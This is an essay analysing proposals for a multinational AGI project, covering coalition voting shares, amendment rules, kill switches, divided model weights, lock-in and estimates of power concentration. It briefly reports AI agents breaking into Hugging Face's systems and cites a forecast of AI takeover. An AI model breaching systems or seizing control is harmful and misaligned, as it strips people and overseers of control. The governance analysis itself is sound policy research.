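If an AGI project might end up ruling the world, people should judge its design as they would a constitution. Forethought concludes that several governments should lead the project jointly under a temporary arrangement. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people could do it better after more thought and with help from superintelligence. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

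A deadline helps only if somebody can enforce it. Five years of an intelligence explosion might give the project the means to stay in power, and the governments running it would have the most to lose from a new settlement. The deadline would also achieve little if the project had already trained its AI to defend the temporary arrangement's goals.

Forethought says the chance of a world government makes these features more desirable, but doesn't claim they are best overall. Putting governments in charge could concentrate power further, since they face fewer checks than companies do. It could also make an AI takeover more likely if governments handled alignment less competently.

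### Why several democracies might resist autocracy

Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, partly because each member would worry about losing its power to the others and so would demand checks before joining.

The proposal includes some checks meant to stop the United States from building AGI with its partners and then taking it for itself. The United States would found the project with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The data centres would be in several of these countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that no country could run them alone.

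The other reason is that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. Suppose each of nine leaders has one vote and a 20 percent chance of wanting this, independently of the others. The chance that a majority, at least five, would want it is about 2 percent.

MacAskill and rosehadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), a forum version of Forethought's note, uses a simpler model with the same 20 percent figure. If n leaders would all have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that they all want to is 0.2 to the power n, or 0.16 percent for four leaders. But n may be much smaller than the number of members. If one country held most of the votes, n would be 1 for every decision that needed only a simple majority.

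Both calculations assume that leaders turn authoritarian independently. A commenter on the forum doubted this, because citizens of democracies often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. The same political movement could therefore win in several countries at once. Suppose a shared cause, such as a major war, turns all four leaders authoritarian in 5 percent of cases, while each leader's overall risk stays at 20 percent. The chance that all four turn is then about 5 percent, roughly 30 times the original estimate. That is a quarter of the risk with one leader, so a coalition still helps, but much less than it would if the leaders turned authoritarian independently.

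Mutual fear is also an incomplete safeguard. It gives members a reason to stop one country from ruling the others, but their leaders might agree to help one another stay in office. Each would gain power at home without losing any to a foreigner. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that several countries writing an AI's constitution together would be less likely to make it entirely loyal to one head of state. That seems right, but an AI loyal to nine heads of state could be just as dangerous to their citizens. They would still need parliaments and courts at home that could find out what the project was doing.

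### Whether a global body would represent more moral views

A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Forethought fears that pushing hard for one could make any joint project less likely and leave the US government to go ahead alone. A coalition would require the United States to give up less. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries could get most of the benefits by influencing a few important decisions while the United States ran the project day to day. They would also have some leverage, such as threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects.

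Forethought also argues that a global body would add little moral diversity. Most beings whose interests matter are animals, digital minds or people who don't yet exist, and neither a coalition nor a global body would give them a vote. Among living people, going from one ruler to 100 million people with a say is an increase of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from 100 million to 8 billion adds slightly less than two. The eight countries that Forethought considers most likely to take part already have about 750 million people, so including the rest of the world would add only about one order of magnitude.

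This headcount argument against a global body applies almost as strongly to a coalition. The United States alone has about 340 million people, so by the same measure, a coalition of 750 million improves on an American project by only a third of an order of magnitude. The case for a coalition over a single democracy therefore has to rest on the coalition's resistance to autocracy.

Headcount is also a poor measure of moral diversity. Suppose the world has 20 equally common moral views. A single ruler holds one of them, while a hundred people chosen at random from the whole world have about an 89 percent chance of including all 20. Nearly all the gain comes from the first hundred people, and billions more add almost nothing.

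But suppose only 12 of the views exist in the countries that form a coalition. Going from its 750 million people to the whole world, the last order of magnitude, then adds the other eight. It matters which views are missing. All eight likely member countries are rich, none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. Including the rest of the world could therefore add much more variety than one order of magnitude suggests.

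Counting governments instead of people also changes the result, making the step from the coalition to the world the larger one. Going from one state to a coalition of eight multiplies the number of governments by eight, while going from eight to the UN's 193 members multiplies it by about 24. However, a dictatorship's delegate may speak for only a few people. Admitting China would bring in 1.4 billion people but perhaps only the views of its party leaders.

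Forethought wants moral diversity because it allows compromise between different views and makes it likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. A coalition of eight democracies with opposition parties might do fairly well at including thoughtful decision-makers. It would do less to allow compromise, because people outside the coalition would have no votes to trade.

### The survey on strong leaders

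Forethought's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely than a coalition of democracies to become authoritarian. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 percent.

The survey's publisher, Pew Research Center, reports a much lower overall figure in *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). The median across all 24 countries was 31 percent, based on interviews with about 31,000 adults in 2023. Support ranged from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. The 64 percent figure is probably a population-weighted average. India has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' population, so it alone would contribute about 35 of the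 64 percentage points.

The median describes a typical country, so it is more relevant to a body in which every country has one vote, while the weighted average is more relevant to a body in which every person has one. The survey therefore gives little reason to fear global bodies in general, and any fear of a one-person-one-vote body rests largely on answers from India.

Even the higher figure doesn't show that most people want to abolish democracy. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, which covers the same survey, found that majorities in every country considered representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77 percent. The median was 26 percent for rule by a strong leader free from parliament and the courts, and 15 percent for military rule. When Pew asked people in their own words how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing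 it with an undemocratic system. Indians who want a strong leader for India also may not want a foreign leader to rule the world.

Pew didn't survey China or Russia, so its results can't represent the whole world. Even in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, all likely members of a coalition of democracies, at least a quarter of people approved of a strong leader. Support was generally lower in richer countries. The survey can't show whether wealth causes this difference, but if it does, AGI might reduce support for strong leaders in poorer countries by making them rich.

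### Legitimacy, consent and exclusion

Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the coalition it proposes and more likely to include China. It calls the small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's people, but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI.

People may be more open to a world government than politicians assume. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli describe a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only when the researchers didn't specify what kind it would be and gave every country equal weight. EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues* reports overwhelming support in various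 countries for a democratic version that would deal with problems such as climate change. These results count against the claim that the public would never accept a global body, but they don't show that people would consent to rule by a coalition, since the popular version was democratic and the respondents weren't judging an AI project.

A coalition strong enough to dominate the world would take power from everyone outside it, even if it later treated them well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. A coalition of 750 million people would leave about nine-tenths of humanity subject to that kind of power. The coalition's own citizens might not have agreed to its dominance either, because a fast intelligence explosion could be over before anyone held an election or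 a referendum.

One proposal in the Forethought series would give other countries a say without making them run the project. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other nations to draft treaties on the problems ahead. A month is very little time to agree on treaties that might last for centuries, and it is unclear whether anyone could enforce them.

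Exclusion could also provoke conflict. Governments that expect a world government without them might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. To discourage this, Forethought's proposal would give countries that stopped training frontier models access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI. China could join, though not as a founder, and the proposal leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely.

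China probably wouldn't accept a minor role in an American-led body that set the goals of superintelligence. The promise to respect sovereignty would be somewhat more credible from nine governments than from one, since any of them could object to breaking it. But as with Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, outsiders couldn't punish a breach once the coalition dominated.

Making China a full member of a global body would give China less reason to race or attack. However, one of the two protections against autocracy is that the median leader of a democracy rarely wants to be an autocrat, and this protection would be weaker in a body open to every state, where the median leader may already be one. Members would still fear one another, which could prevent any of them from ruling the rest. But autocratic members might agree that the AI should help every existing government stay in power, which would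 lock in many regimes at once.

### Why a coalition would be hard to stop

A coalition would be harder for outsiders to oppose than a single country. Forethought notes that if one country led, others could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking equipment until they got access to its AI. Such threats would be less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain. These strengths could help a coalition finish the project safely, but they would also remove some of the last outside checks on lock-in.

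Other coalition members would provide part of the check on the United States. For example, until the project could make its own chipmaking machines, the Dutch government could block exports of Dutch machines if the United States broke the agreement. The coalition's control of the chip supply would also be incomplete without Taiwan.

Suppose a single democracy's project has a 30 percent chance of dominating the world, and a 20 percent chance of becoming an autocracy if it does, so the overall risk of a world autocracy is 6 percent. A coalition might have a 60 percent chance of dominating but only a 5 percent chance of then becoming autocratic, for an overall risk of 3 percent. With these invented numbers, the coalition halves the risk of a world autocracy but doubles the chance that most people will live under a world government in which they have no say.

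Which project is safer depends on which risk one fears most. A dominant coalition wouldn't necessarily lock in its values, and its members could keep arguing and changing their minds. But as with any singleton, no outside power could correct an error they all shared.

### Talks between the United States and China

No coalition or global body controls advanced AI, and governments have not come close to creating one that does. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

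China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. But he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents this as a clear difference between the two leaders.

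The most specific commitment was about weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military actions on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

The agreement hasn't ended the competition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

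Keeping AI under human control could prevent an accidental war or an AI takeover, but it doesn't determine which humans have control. A president who personally commanded an army of obedient robots would satisfy both Xi's wording and Bessent's. To reduce the risk of lock-in, an agreement would have to require that several people share the decision, each of them able to refuse.

### UN bodies and their rivals

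The United Nations has two new AI bodies, and neither can give orders to AI developers. One of them, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence. Its first thematic brief examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that countries may need to treat AI safety as part of their collective security, and not only as a question of how companies are run. Governments could use that idea to justify a stronger global body, but the panel's leaders declined to recommend policies in its first annual report because they thought doing so would politicise its work.

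The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that states still disagree about what institutions they want. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the last meeting under its current mandate.

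Both leading countries are building groups of their own. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths and has 24 signatories, including Germany and the Netherlands. Like Forethought's coalition, it deals with the chip supply chain, but its declaration is not binding and it doesn't run an AI project. It also isn't limited to democracies, since Kazakhstan joined in June.

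The UN panel's annual report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If both countries stayed out of a global body, its members would have only about a tenth of that computing power, even if every other country joined.

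## How voting and amendment rules affect lock-in

A coalition or global body needs a rule for changing its AI's goals. If one member can change the goals alone, that member controls the AI. If every member has to agree, no member can make the AI serve its own interests, but any member can stop the others from correcting a mistake. A rule that prevents capture by one member can therefore help lock in whatever goals the founders wrote.

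Take the earlier example of nine leaders who each have one vote and a 20 percent chance of supporting autocracy, and suppose that each also has a 90 percent chance of supporting a change that would correct a real mistake. If they decide independently, these are the chances that each change passes:

| Votes needed | Correction passes | Autocratic change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 2% |
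| 6 of 9 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 8 of 9 | 77% | 0.002% |
| 9 of 9 | 39% | 0.00005% |

Requiring nine votes instead of six reduces an already small risk, but then most corrections fail. Real leaders influence one another, so all of these thresholds would be less safe than they appear in the table.

### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

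For example, suppose an AI gives animal welfare a weight of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and two governments with vetoes prefer 3 and 5. Both would accept any new weight between 1 and 5, because it would be closer to what each of them wants. Giving a veto to a third government that prefers 4 makes no difference, since it would accept those weights too. But if a government that prefers 1 gets a veto, it can block any change.

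A coalition of like-minded democracies could have many vetoes and still revise its AI's goals fairly easily. Those vetoes would offer little protection against an error that all the members shared. A global body would include governments whose views differ more, which would make both harmful changes and corrections harder. Tsebelis points out that whether stability is desirable depends on whether one likes the status quo.

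In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf explains how governments can become stuck with policies that no longer work. He studied West Germany and the European Community, where many central decisions needed unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement among member governments. If governments can't agree on a common policy in the first place, each remains free to act alone. But once they have adopted a policy they can't easily leave, it stays in force until they agree to change it, even if only one member still prefers it. The Community's farm policy encouraged overproduction and its cost kept rising, but governments struggled to reform it.

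An AGI project would go through the same shift. If its founders couldn't agree on an alignment target, they would have no joint AI. Once the AI was running, it would keep its existing goals if they couldn't agree on a change. Governments that accept a flawed target to get the project started should expect trouble replacing that target later.

Scharpf adds that governments guard their vetoes, so a joint-decision system can block its own reform. He doubted that more majority voting would change much in practice, which was probably too pessimistic. According to Tsebelis, the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, and the Community then passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. But changing the treaties still required unanimity, so the governments had made ordinary policy easier to change but not the basic rules.

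### The vote shares in the draft treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty for a coalition project, published by Forethought, gives members votes in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52 percent, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for countries in good standing, which must not train frontier models without the project's permission. Later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent.

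Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including changes to fundamental parts of the alignment target, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States could block any major change, because everyone else together has only 48 percent of the votes. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. With the other eight founders, it would reach 67 percent, a third of a point above the threshold. If those eight had equal shares, a single refusal would reduce the total to 65.1 percent, and the United States would need votes from non-founders.

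The largest founder might prefer to seek votes from outside the founding group from the start. With the support of investors and countries in good standing that together held 15 percent of the votes, it would have two-thirds without any other founder. Requiring six founders to agree prevents this, since any four could still refuse. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes that requirement, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. If governments adopted the draft as it stands, the other founders would lack their most important protection.

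The treaty also leaves a gap in how to count votes. Companies may buy some of the 23 percent, but they get no votes, and the draft doesn't specify whether their equity still counts towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft promises influence over decisions only to members. The table shows what the United States would need to reach two-thirds in each case:

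| Equity that carries no votes | If it is left out of the total | If it counts towards the total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' 23% | The US has 67.5% and needs nobody else | The US has 52% and needs 14.7 of the 25 points that others can cast |
| Companies' 23% and the 10% for countries in good standing | The US has 77.6% and needs nobody else | The US has 52% and needs 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points |

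Under the treaty text, the United States could rewrite the AI's goals alone if the companies' equity were not counted. Counting it would have the same effect as a permanent vote against every change. Tsebelis describes a similar effect in the European Parliament, where some amendments need a majority of all members, so if a quarter of them are absent, an amendment needs two-thirds of those present.

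This gap would matter from the beginning, because the project would sell the 23 percent in stages. If unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would start with 67.5 percent of the vote, probably while members were choosing the first alignment target. Selling slightly more than one percentage point of the equity to other governments would bring the U.S. share of the vote below two-thirds.

Members could also disagree about which parts of the alignment target are fundamental. The treaty text treats constraints on the AI's constitution, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person, as major decisions. The United States could decide everything within those constraints by simple majority. The UN Security Council has a similar boundary, since its permanent members can't veto procedural matters. But van der Merwe and Hadshar report in *Research note on the UN Charter* that within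 a couple of years the United States and the Soviet Union were using the veto on matters unrelated to war and peace.

### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rules achieve little if one member can take the computers. MacAskill proposes kill switches and divided models to prevent this. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the founders would have to combine six of their nine parts to unlock the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

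Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with additional notes, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a simple case, any two of three members can recover a secret key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the members receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point lies on infinitely many lines, so one member can't work out the key. When six of nine members must cooperate, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

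This would protect a stored model much better than a running one. Once the founders had unlocked the weights, a government that controlled a data centre might be able to copy them from its computers. The United States could also train a new model without the old weights, using what the project's contractors had learned. But it would have no veto, because any six of the other eight founders could unlock the model and run it on computers outside American territory. The lack of a veto would give the partners real power, but might also make the United States refuse to join.

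A kill switch can stop an AI but can't change its goals. If the United States refused to correct the alignment target, its partners could threaten to shut down the AI, but their hospitals and armies might rely on it by then. If each leader could shut down everything alone, one reckless leader could blackmail the rest. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce that risk, but the United States would then only need to dissuade enough of them to prevent a shutdown.

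MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept these switches. He mentions an alternative that Finnveden suggested, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. This weaker arrangement would be easier to accept, because the United States would still have its own chips even if all the other founders destroyed theirs.

The partners would also need to know that nobody was running a secret copy. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised AGI project set up a team to develop technology for verifying agreements that limit AI, which suggests that adequate tools don't yet exist. Perfect verification would show whether a member had broken the rules, but it wouldn't help against a member that followed them and refused to change them.

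### Intelsat and the UN Charter

Intelsat and the United Nations both started with rules that favoured powerful members and a plan to review those rules later. Intelsat, which owned and ran a global satellite communications system, is the model for MacAskill's treaty. This table compares their histories:

| | Intelsat | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement | August 1964 | June 1945 |
| Advantage for powerful members | The US had 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5% | Five permanent members of the Security Council each had a veto |
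| Planned review | The US had to convene talks on a definitive agreement | A review conference had to go on the agenda after ten years |
| Result | New terms in February 1973 capped the US at 40% | The conference never took place, and the permanent members still have their vetoes |

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States agreed to renegotiate Intelsat's interim terms because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. The United States tried to make the interim period as long as possible, and in return for promising to renegotiate, it got control over early decisions. The most important of these was the choice of satellite, and the American government got the system it wanted, which would reach developing countries.

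Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percent from other members. Stating the required outside support directly avoids the draft treaty's problem with non-voting equity. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that much between them, so European countries alone couldn't block those decisions forever. A threshold that falls over time is one way out of the joint-decision trap. It would be risky for changes to an AI's goals, because a member that wanted a dangerous change could wait until the change needed less support.

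Intelsat's renegotiation was also slow. The first conference opened in February 1969, and the new terms took effect four years later. If talks on a permanent AGI settlement took as long, they would have to begin within a year of AGI to meet the draft treaty's five-year deadline.

The United Nations can amend its Charter only if two-thirds of its members ratify the change, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each permanent member can therefore block any attempt to remove its veto. *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, which took effect in August 1965, enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. All five amendments to the Charter date from 1965 to 1973. They made room for countries that joined after decolonisation but left the permanent members' vetoes in place.

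Some of the UN Charter's most lasting features could easily have been different. Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider it close to inevitable that the great powers would get a veto, but not that France would be among them. France got its seat largely because Churchill demanded it. He wanted another European power to balance American influence, and France had to be persuaded to accept. It has had a veto for 81 years. The choice of founders for an AGI project could likewise last long after the reasons for it have gone.

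Intelsat and the UN differ in two ways that could explain their different results. Intelsat's members had to negotiate new terms, whereas UN members only had to consider holding a conference. The United States expected to lose influence over satellites anyway, while the permanent members had no reason to expect to lose their vetoes. Two cases are not enough to tell which difference mattered more, but an AGI leader whose advantage kept growing would be more like the permanent members.

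UN members have also changed how the Charter works without amending it. They treat a permanent member's abstention as agreement. In 1971 the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat from the government in Taipei, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's. Tsebelis expects judges or officials to make policy when a political system can't. An AI trained to follow the founders' original meaning might rule out such reinterpretation. But an AI free to reinterpret its own rules would have a power that no member had voted to give it.

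### How long constitutions last

National constitutions rarely last as long as their drafters hope. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 of them in independent states since 1789. By 2006, states had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. More than half of all constitutions don't last 20 years.

In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) argue that the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious executive, especially during a war or other crisis. A leader who finds the constitution too restrictive can change it legally if the amendment rules are flexible, but has more reason to abandon it entirely if they are rigid. Constitutions therefore tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. The US Constitution is an exception, since it has lasted a long time despite being hard to amend, and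 they compare it to Jeanne Calment, who was smoking at 118 and lived to 122.

A long-lived constitution doesn't necessarily lock in its original contents, since flexible amendment lets people change them gradually. Larger changes, though, have often come from people who didn't follow the existing amendment procedure. Elkins and colleagues call such revisions replacements. They compared 92 features of constitutional texts before and after changes, and found that the correlation with the earlier version was 0.98 for amended constitutions but only 0.53 for replacements.

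If loyal AI systems enforced a treaty and refused to obey anyone who bypassed its amendment procedure, nobody could replace it as leaders replaced those 518 constitutions. Rigid rules have usually shortened a constitution's life, but they might make such a treaty permanent. Blocking replacement would also have benefits, because some past replacements were meant to remove limits on a ruler's power. But the founders would need to make legal change much easier than if a later generation could still start again.

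A constitution's risk of being replaced peaks at about age 15 and then declines, according to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins, 2009). This may be partly because the weakest constitutions have already failed by then. If international agreements follow a similar pattern, an interim arrangement that outlasts its deadline could become harder to replace each year.

### Fixed votes and expiry dates

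Forethought recommends giving each country a fixed number of votes because AGI could make rapid population growth possible. Under one person, one vote, a country of five million people that created a billion digital citizens could outvote the 750 million people in the coalition's likely member countries. Fixed votes prevent this, but they preserve the balance of power that existed when the agreement was made. Forethought accepts that the vote shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

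The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a formula for revising each country's share of the votes, with a limit on how much any share could change at once. Without such a formula, any revision would need the approval of the countries that stood to lose votes. Under the draft treaty, the United States could block any revision by itself.

An expiry date could make the arrangement easier to revise, but its effect depends on what happens if members miss the deadline, which the draft treaty doesn't specify. If the interim rules continued, the United States would keep its 52 percent and could benefit from delay. If the project dissolved, half of its computing power would still be in the United States.

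A better fallback would be new terms that took effect automatically. For example, the American share could drop to 40 percent on a fixed date, as Intelsat's definitive terms required, unless the other founders agreed to postpone the change. The United States could then no longer preserve its majority by refusing to negotiate. The founders would also have to agree on when the five-year period began. In the draft treaty, an expert committee decides, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. A member that influenced the committee could delay the start of the period, but not the final deadline of 2045.

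Even a well-written deadline might fail, because a government could sincerely agree to it and later have good reason to break it once AGI exists. As an invented example, suppose the United States values its interim control at 52 points and a new agreement giving it a 40 percent share at 40 points, plus whatever it gains from its partners' cooperation. Before AGI, the partners' chips, researchers and money might be worth 20 points, so the United States would prefer the new agreement, at 60 points. After AGI, its own AI could replace most of these contributions, which might then be worth only 5 points. The new agreement would then be worth 45, and the United States would do better to keep the old one.

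The leading member could also threaten to leave. Scharpf notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher won major changes in the European Community this way. After AGI, the member that was already most powerful would probably be best able to manage alone. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

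Much depends on how suddenly that advantage appears. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be relatively muted. Slower progress would make the project less necessary, but renegotiation would be more likely to succeed because the partners' chips and researchers would stay valuable for longer.

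The founders could avoid the problem by settling the permanent terms before AGI, while the partners still had something to withhold. But the founders would then lose the main benefit of an interim arrangement, the chance to decide later with more knowledge and with help from superintelligence.

Alternatively, the founders could train the AI to stop helping any member that tried to keep its interim powers after the deadline. This could work even against the United States if alignment succeeded and no member could retrain the AI alone. It would make a procedure permanent while leaving later generations free to choose their own policies. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill makes a similar comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process for experimentation rather than a particular outcome. But that convention also gave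 every state equal votes in the Senate. If an AI protected a similar mistake, later generations could change it only if the founders had trained the AI to let them.

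## A worked comparison of controllers

A coalition may be harder for one leader to capture than a single state, but it may also be more likely to dominate the world. Choosing between them means weighing these risks, which requires at least rough probabilities. Few researchers have published any, and their estimates are for different events.

### Estimates of control by a very small group

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter and on LessWrong in November 2026, Stefan Torges estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. His estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment.

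Torges combined his gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make his guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no independent evidence. He gives wide ranges around his figures.

The total is lower for a reader who doubts its assumptions. Suppose someone sees an 80 percent chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 75 percent chance that alignment succeeds. The chance that both happen and a tiny group takes control is then about 14 percent.

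In most of the takeovers Torges considers, a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. He gives the highest probabilities to two routes. In one, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and in the other, a democracy's leader forms an alliance with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total risk. Torges keeps this figure low mainly because such a leader has to get past the company's own government.

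An alliance with the head of government removes that obstacle. The company supplies the AI, and its partner can keep the police and regulators away. A plan that leaves AI with private companies under government supervision could therefore fail if a company and the head of government cooperate, even if neither could have seized power alone.

The 8 percent figure is the overall chance that a company leader will take control, so it doesn't show that a company is a safer controller than a state. Judging a proposal requires the chance that a company leader will take control if a company is in charge. As an invented example, suppose takeovers by company leaders contribute 8 percentage points to the total risk and takeovers of state projects contribute 5. If companies have an 80 percent chance of leading and state projects have the other 20 percent, the risk is 10 percent under a company and 25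 percent under a state. If each is equally likely to lead, the ranking reverses, with a risk of 16 percent under a company and 10 percent under a state.

Control by 25 people also wouldn't necessarily lock in values. If such a group had a 70 percent chance of fixing its values, Torges's 23 percent would imply a 16 percent chance of lock-in by this route.

### Other published estimates

The 80,000 Hours estimate of less than 1 percent is for stable totalitarianism, which is a narrower event because 25 people could run the world without totalitarian rule or later lose power. The two estimates are still far apart. Given the 14 percent figure above, both could be right only if fewer than about one in 14 of the takeovers Torges has in mind led to stable totalitarianism.

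At the other extreme, the forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default above 50 percent. It argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure would act too slowly to prevent this, and presents a simulation in which the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027. The post says that parts of it are probably wrong and asks for criticism of the model's assumptions. One simulation of this kind is weak support for a probability that high.

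According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, he puts the chance of a good outcome at roughly 25 to 30 percent. In that future, countries coordinate, verify one another's AI hardware and decide democratically what values superintelligent systems should have. He wants a democratic process because a handful of these systems would effectively control the robot armies and the information people see. But by default he expects AI to take over and humanity to go extinct, so much of the remaining 70 to 75 percent consists of futures that Torges excludes by assuming that somebody solves alignment.

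MacAskill estimates in his Forethought essay that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. The variance could fall that much without any lock-in, so his estimate is not the same as a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 points. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that some event this century completely settles which it will be, and nothing changes otherwise. It also falls by about a third if an event is certain to happen but only shifts the probability of the good future from 50 percent to either 79 or 21 percent, which leaves the outcome unsettled.

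MacAskill's essay is more useful on dominance. He expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or allied coalition far more powerful than all others, even if no small group takes control. He gives no probability for this, and the objections about nuclear deterrence and diffusion also apply.

### A formula for comparing controllers

None of these estimates compares a state with a coalition. A simple formula can at least show which disagreements affect the comparison:

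Risk = D × [c × n + (1 − c) × b]

- **D** is the chance that the controller comes to dominate the world.
- **c** is the chance that a small group has captured the controller, if it dominates.
- **n** is the chance that such a narrow group would fix its values.
- **b** is the chance that a controller under broad control would fix its values.

The formula assumes that a dominant controller could make its values last. A reader who thinks this is only 50 percent likely should halve every result.

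Suppose n is 0.7 for every controller. The other inputs in this table are also invented:

| Controller | D | c | Risk if b = 0.2 | Risk if b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3% | 2.9% |
| Single state | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Coalition of democracies | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10% | 4.6% |
| Global body | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15% | 6.9% |

When b is 0.2, the part in brackets for the single state is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. Multiplying by the 0.3 chance of dominance gives 10.5 percent. For the coalition, the part in brackets is 0.25, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 10 percent.

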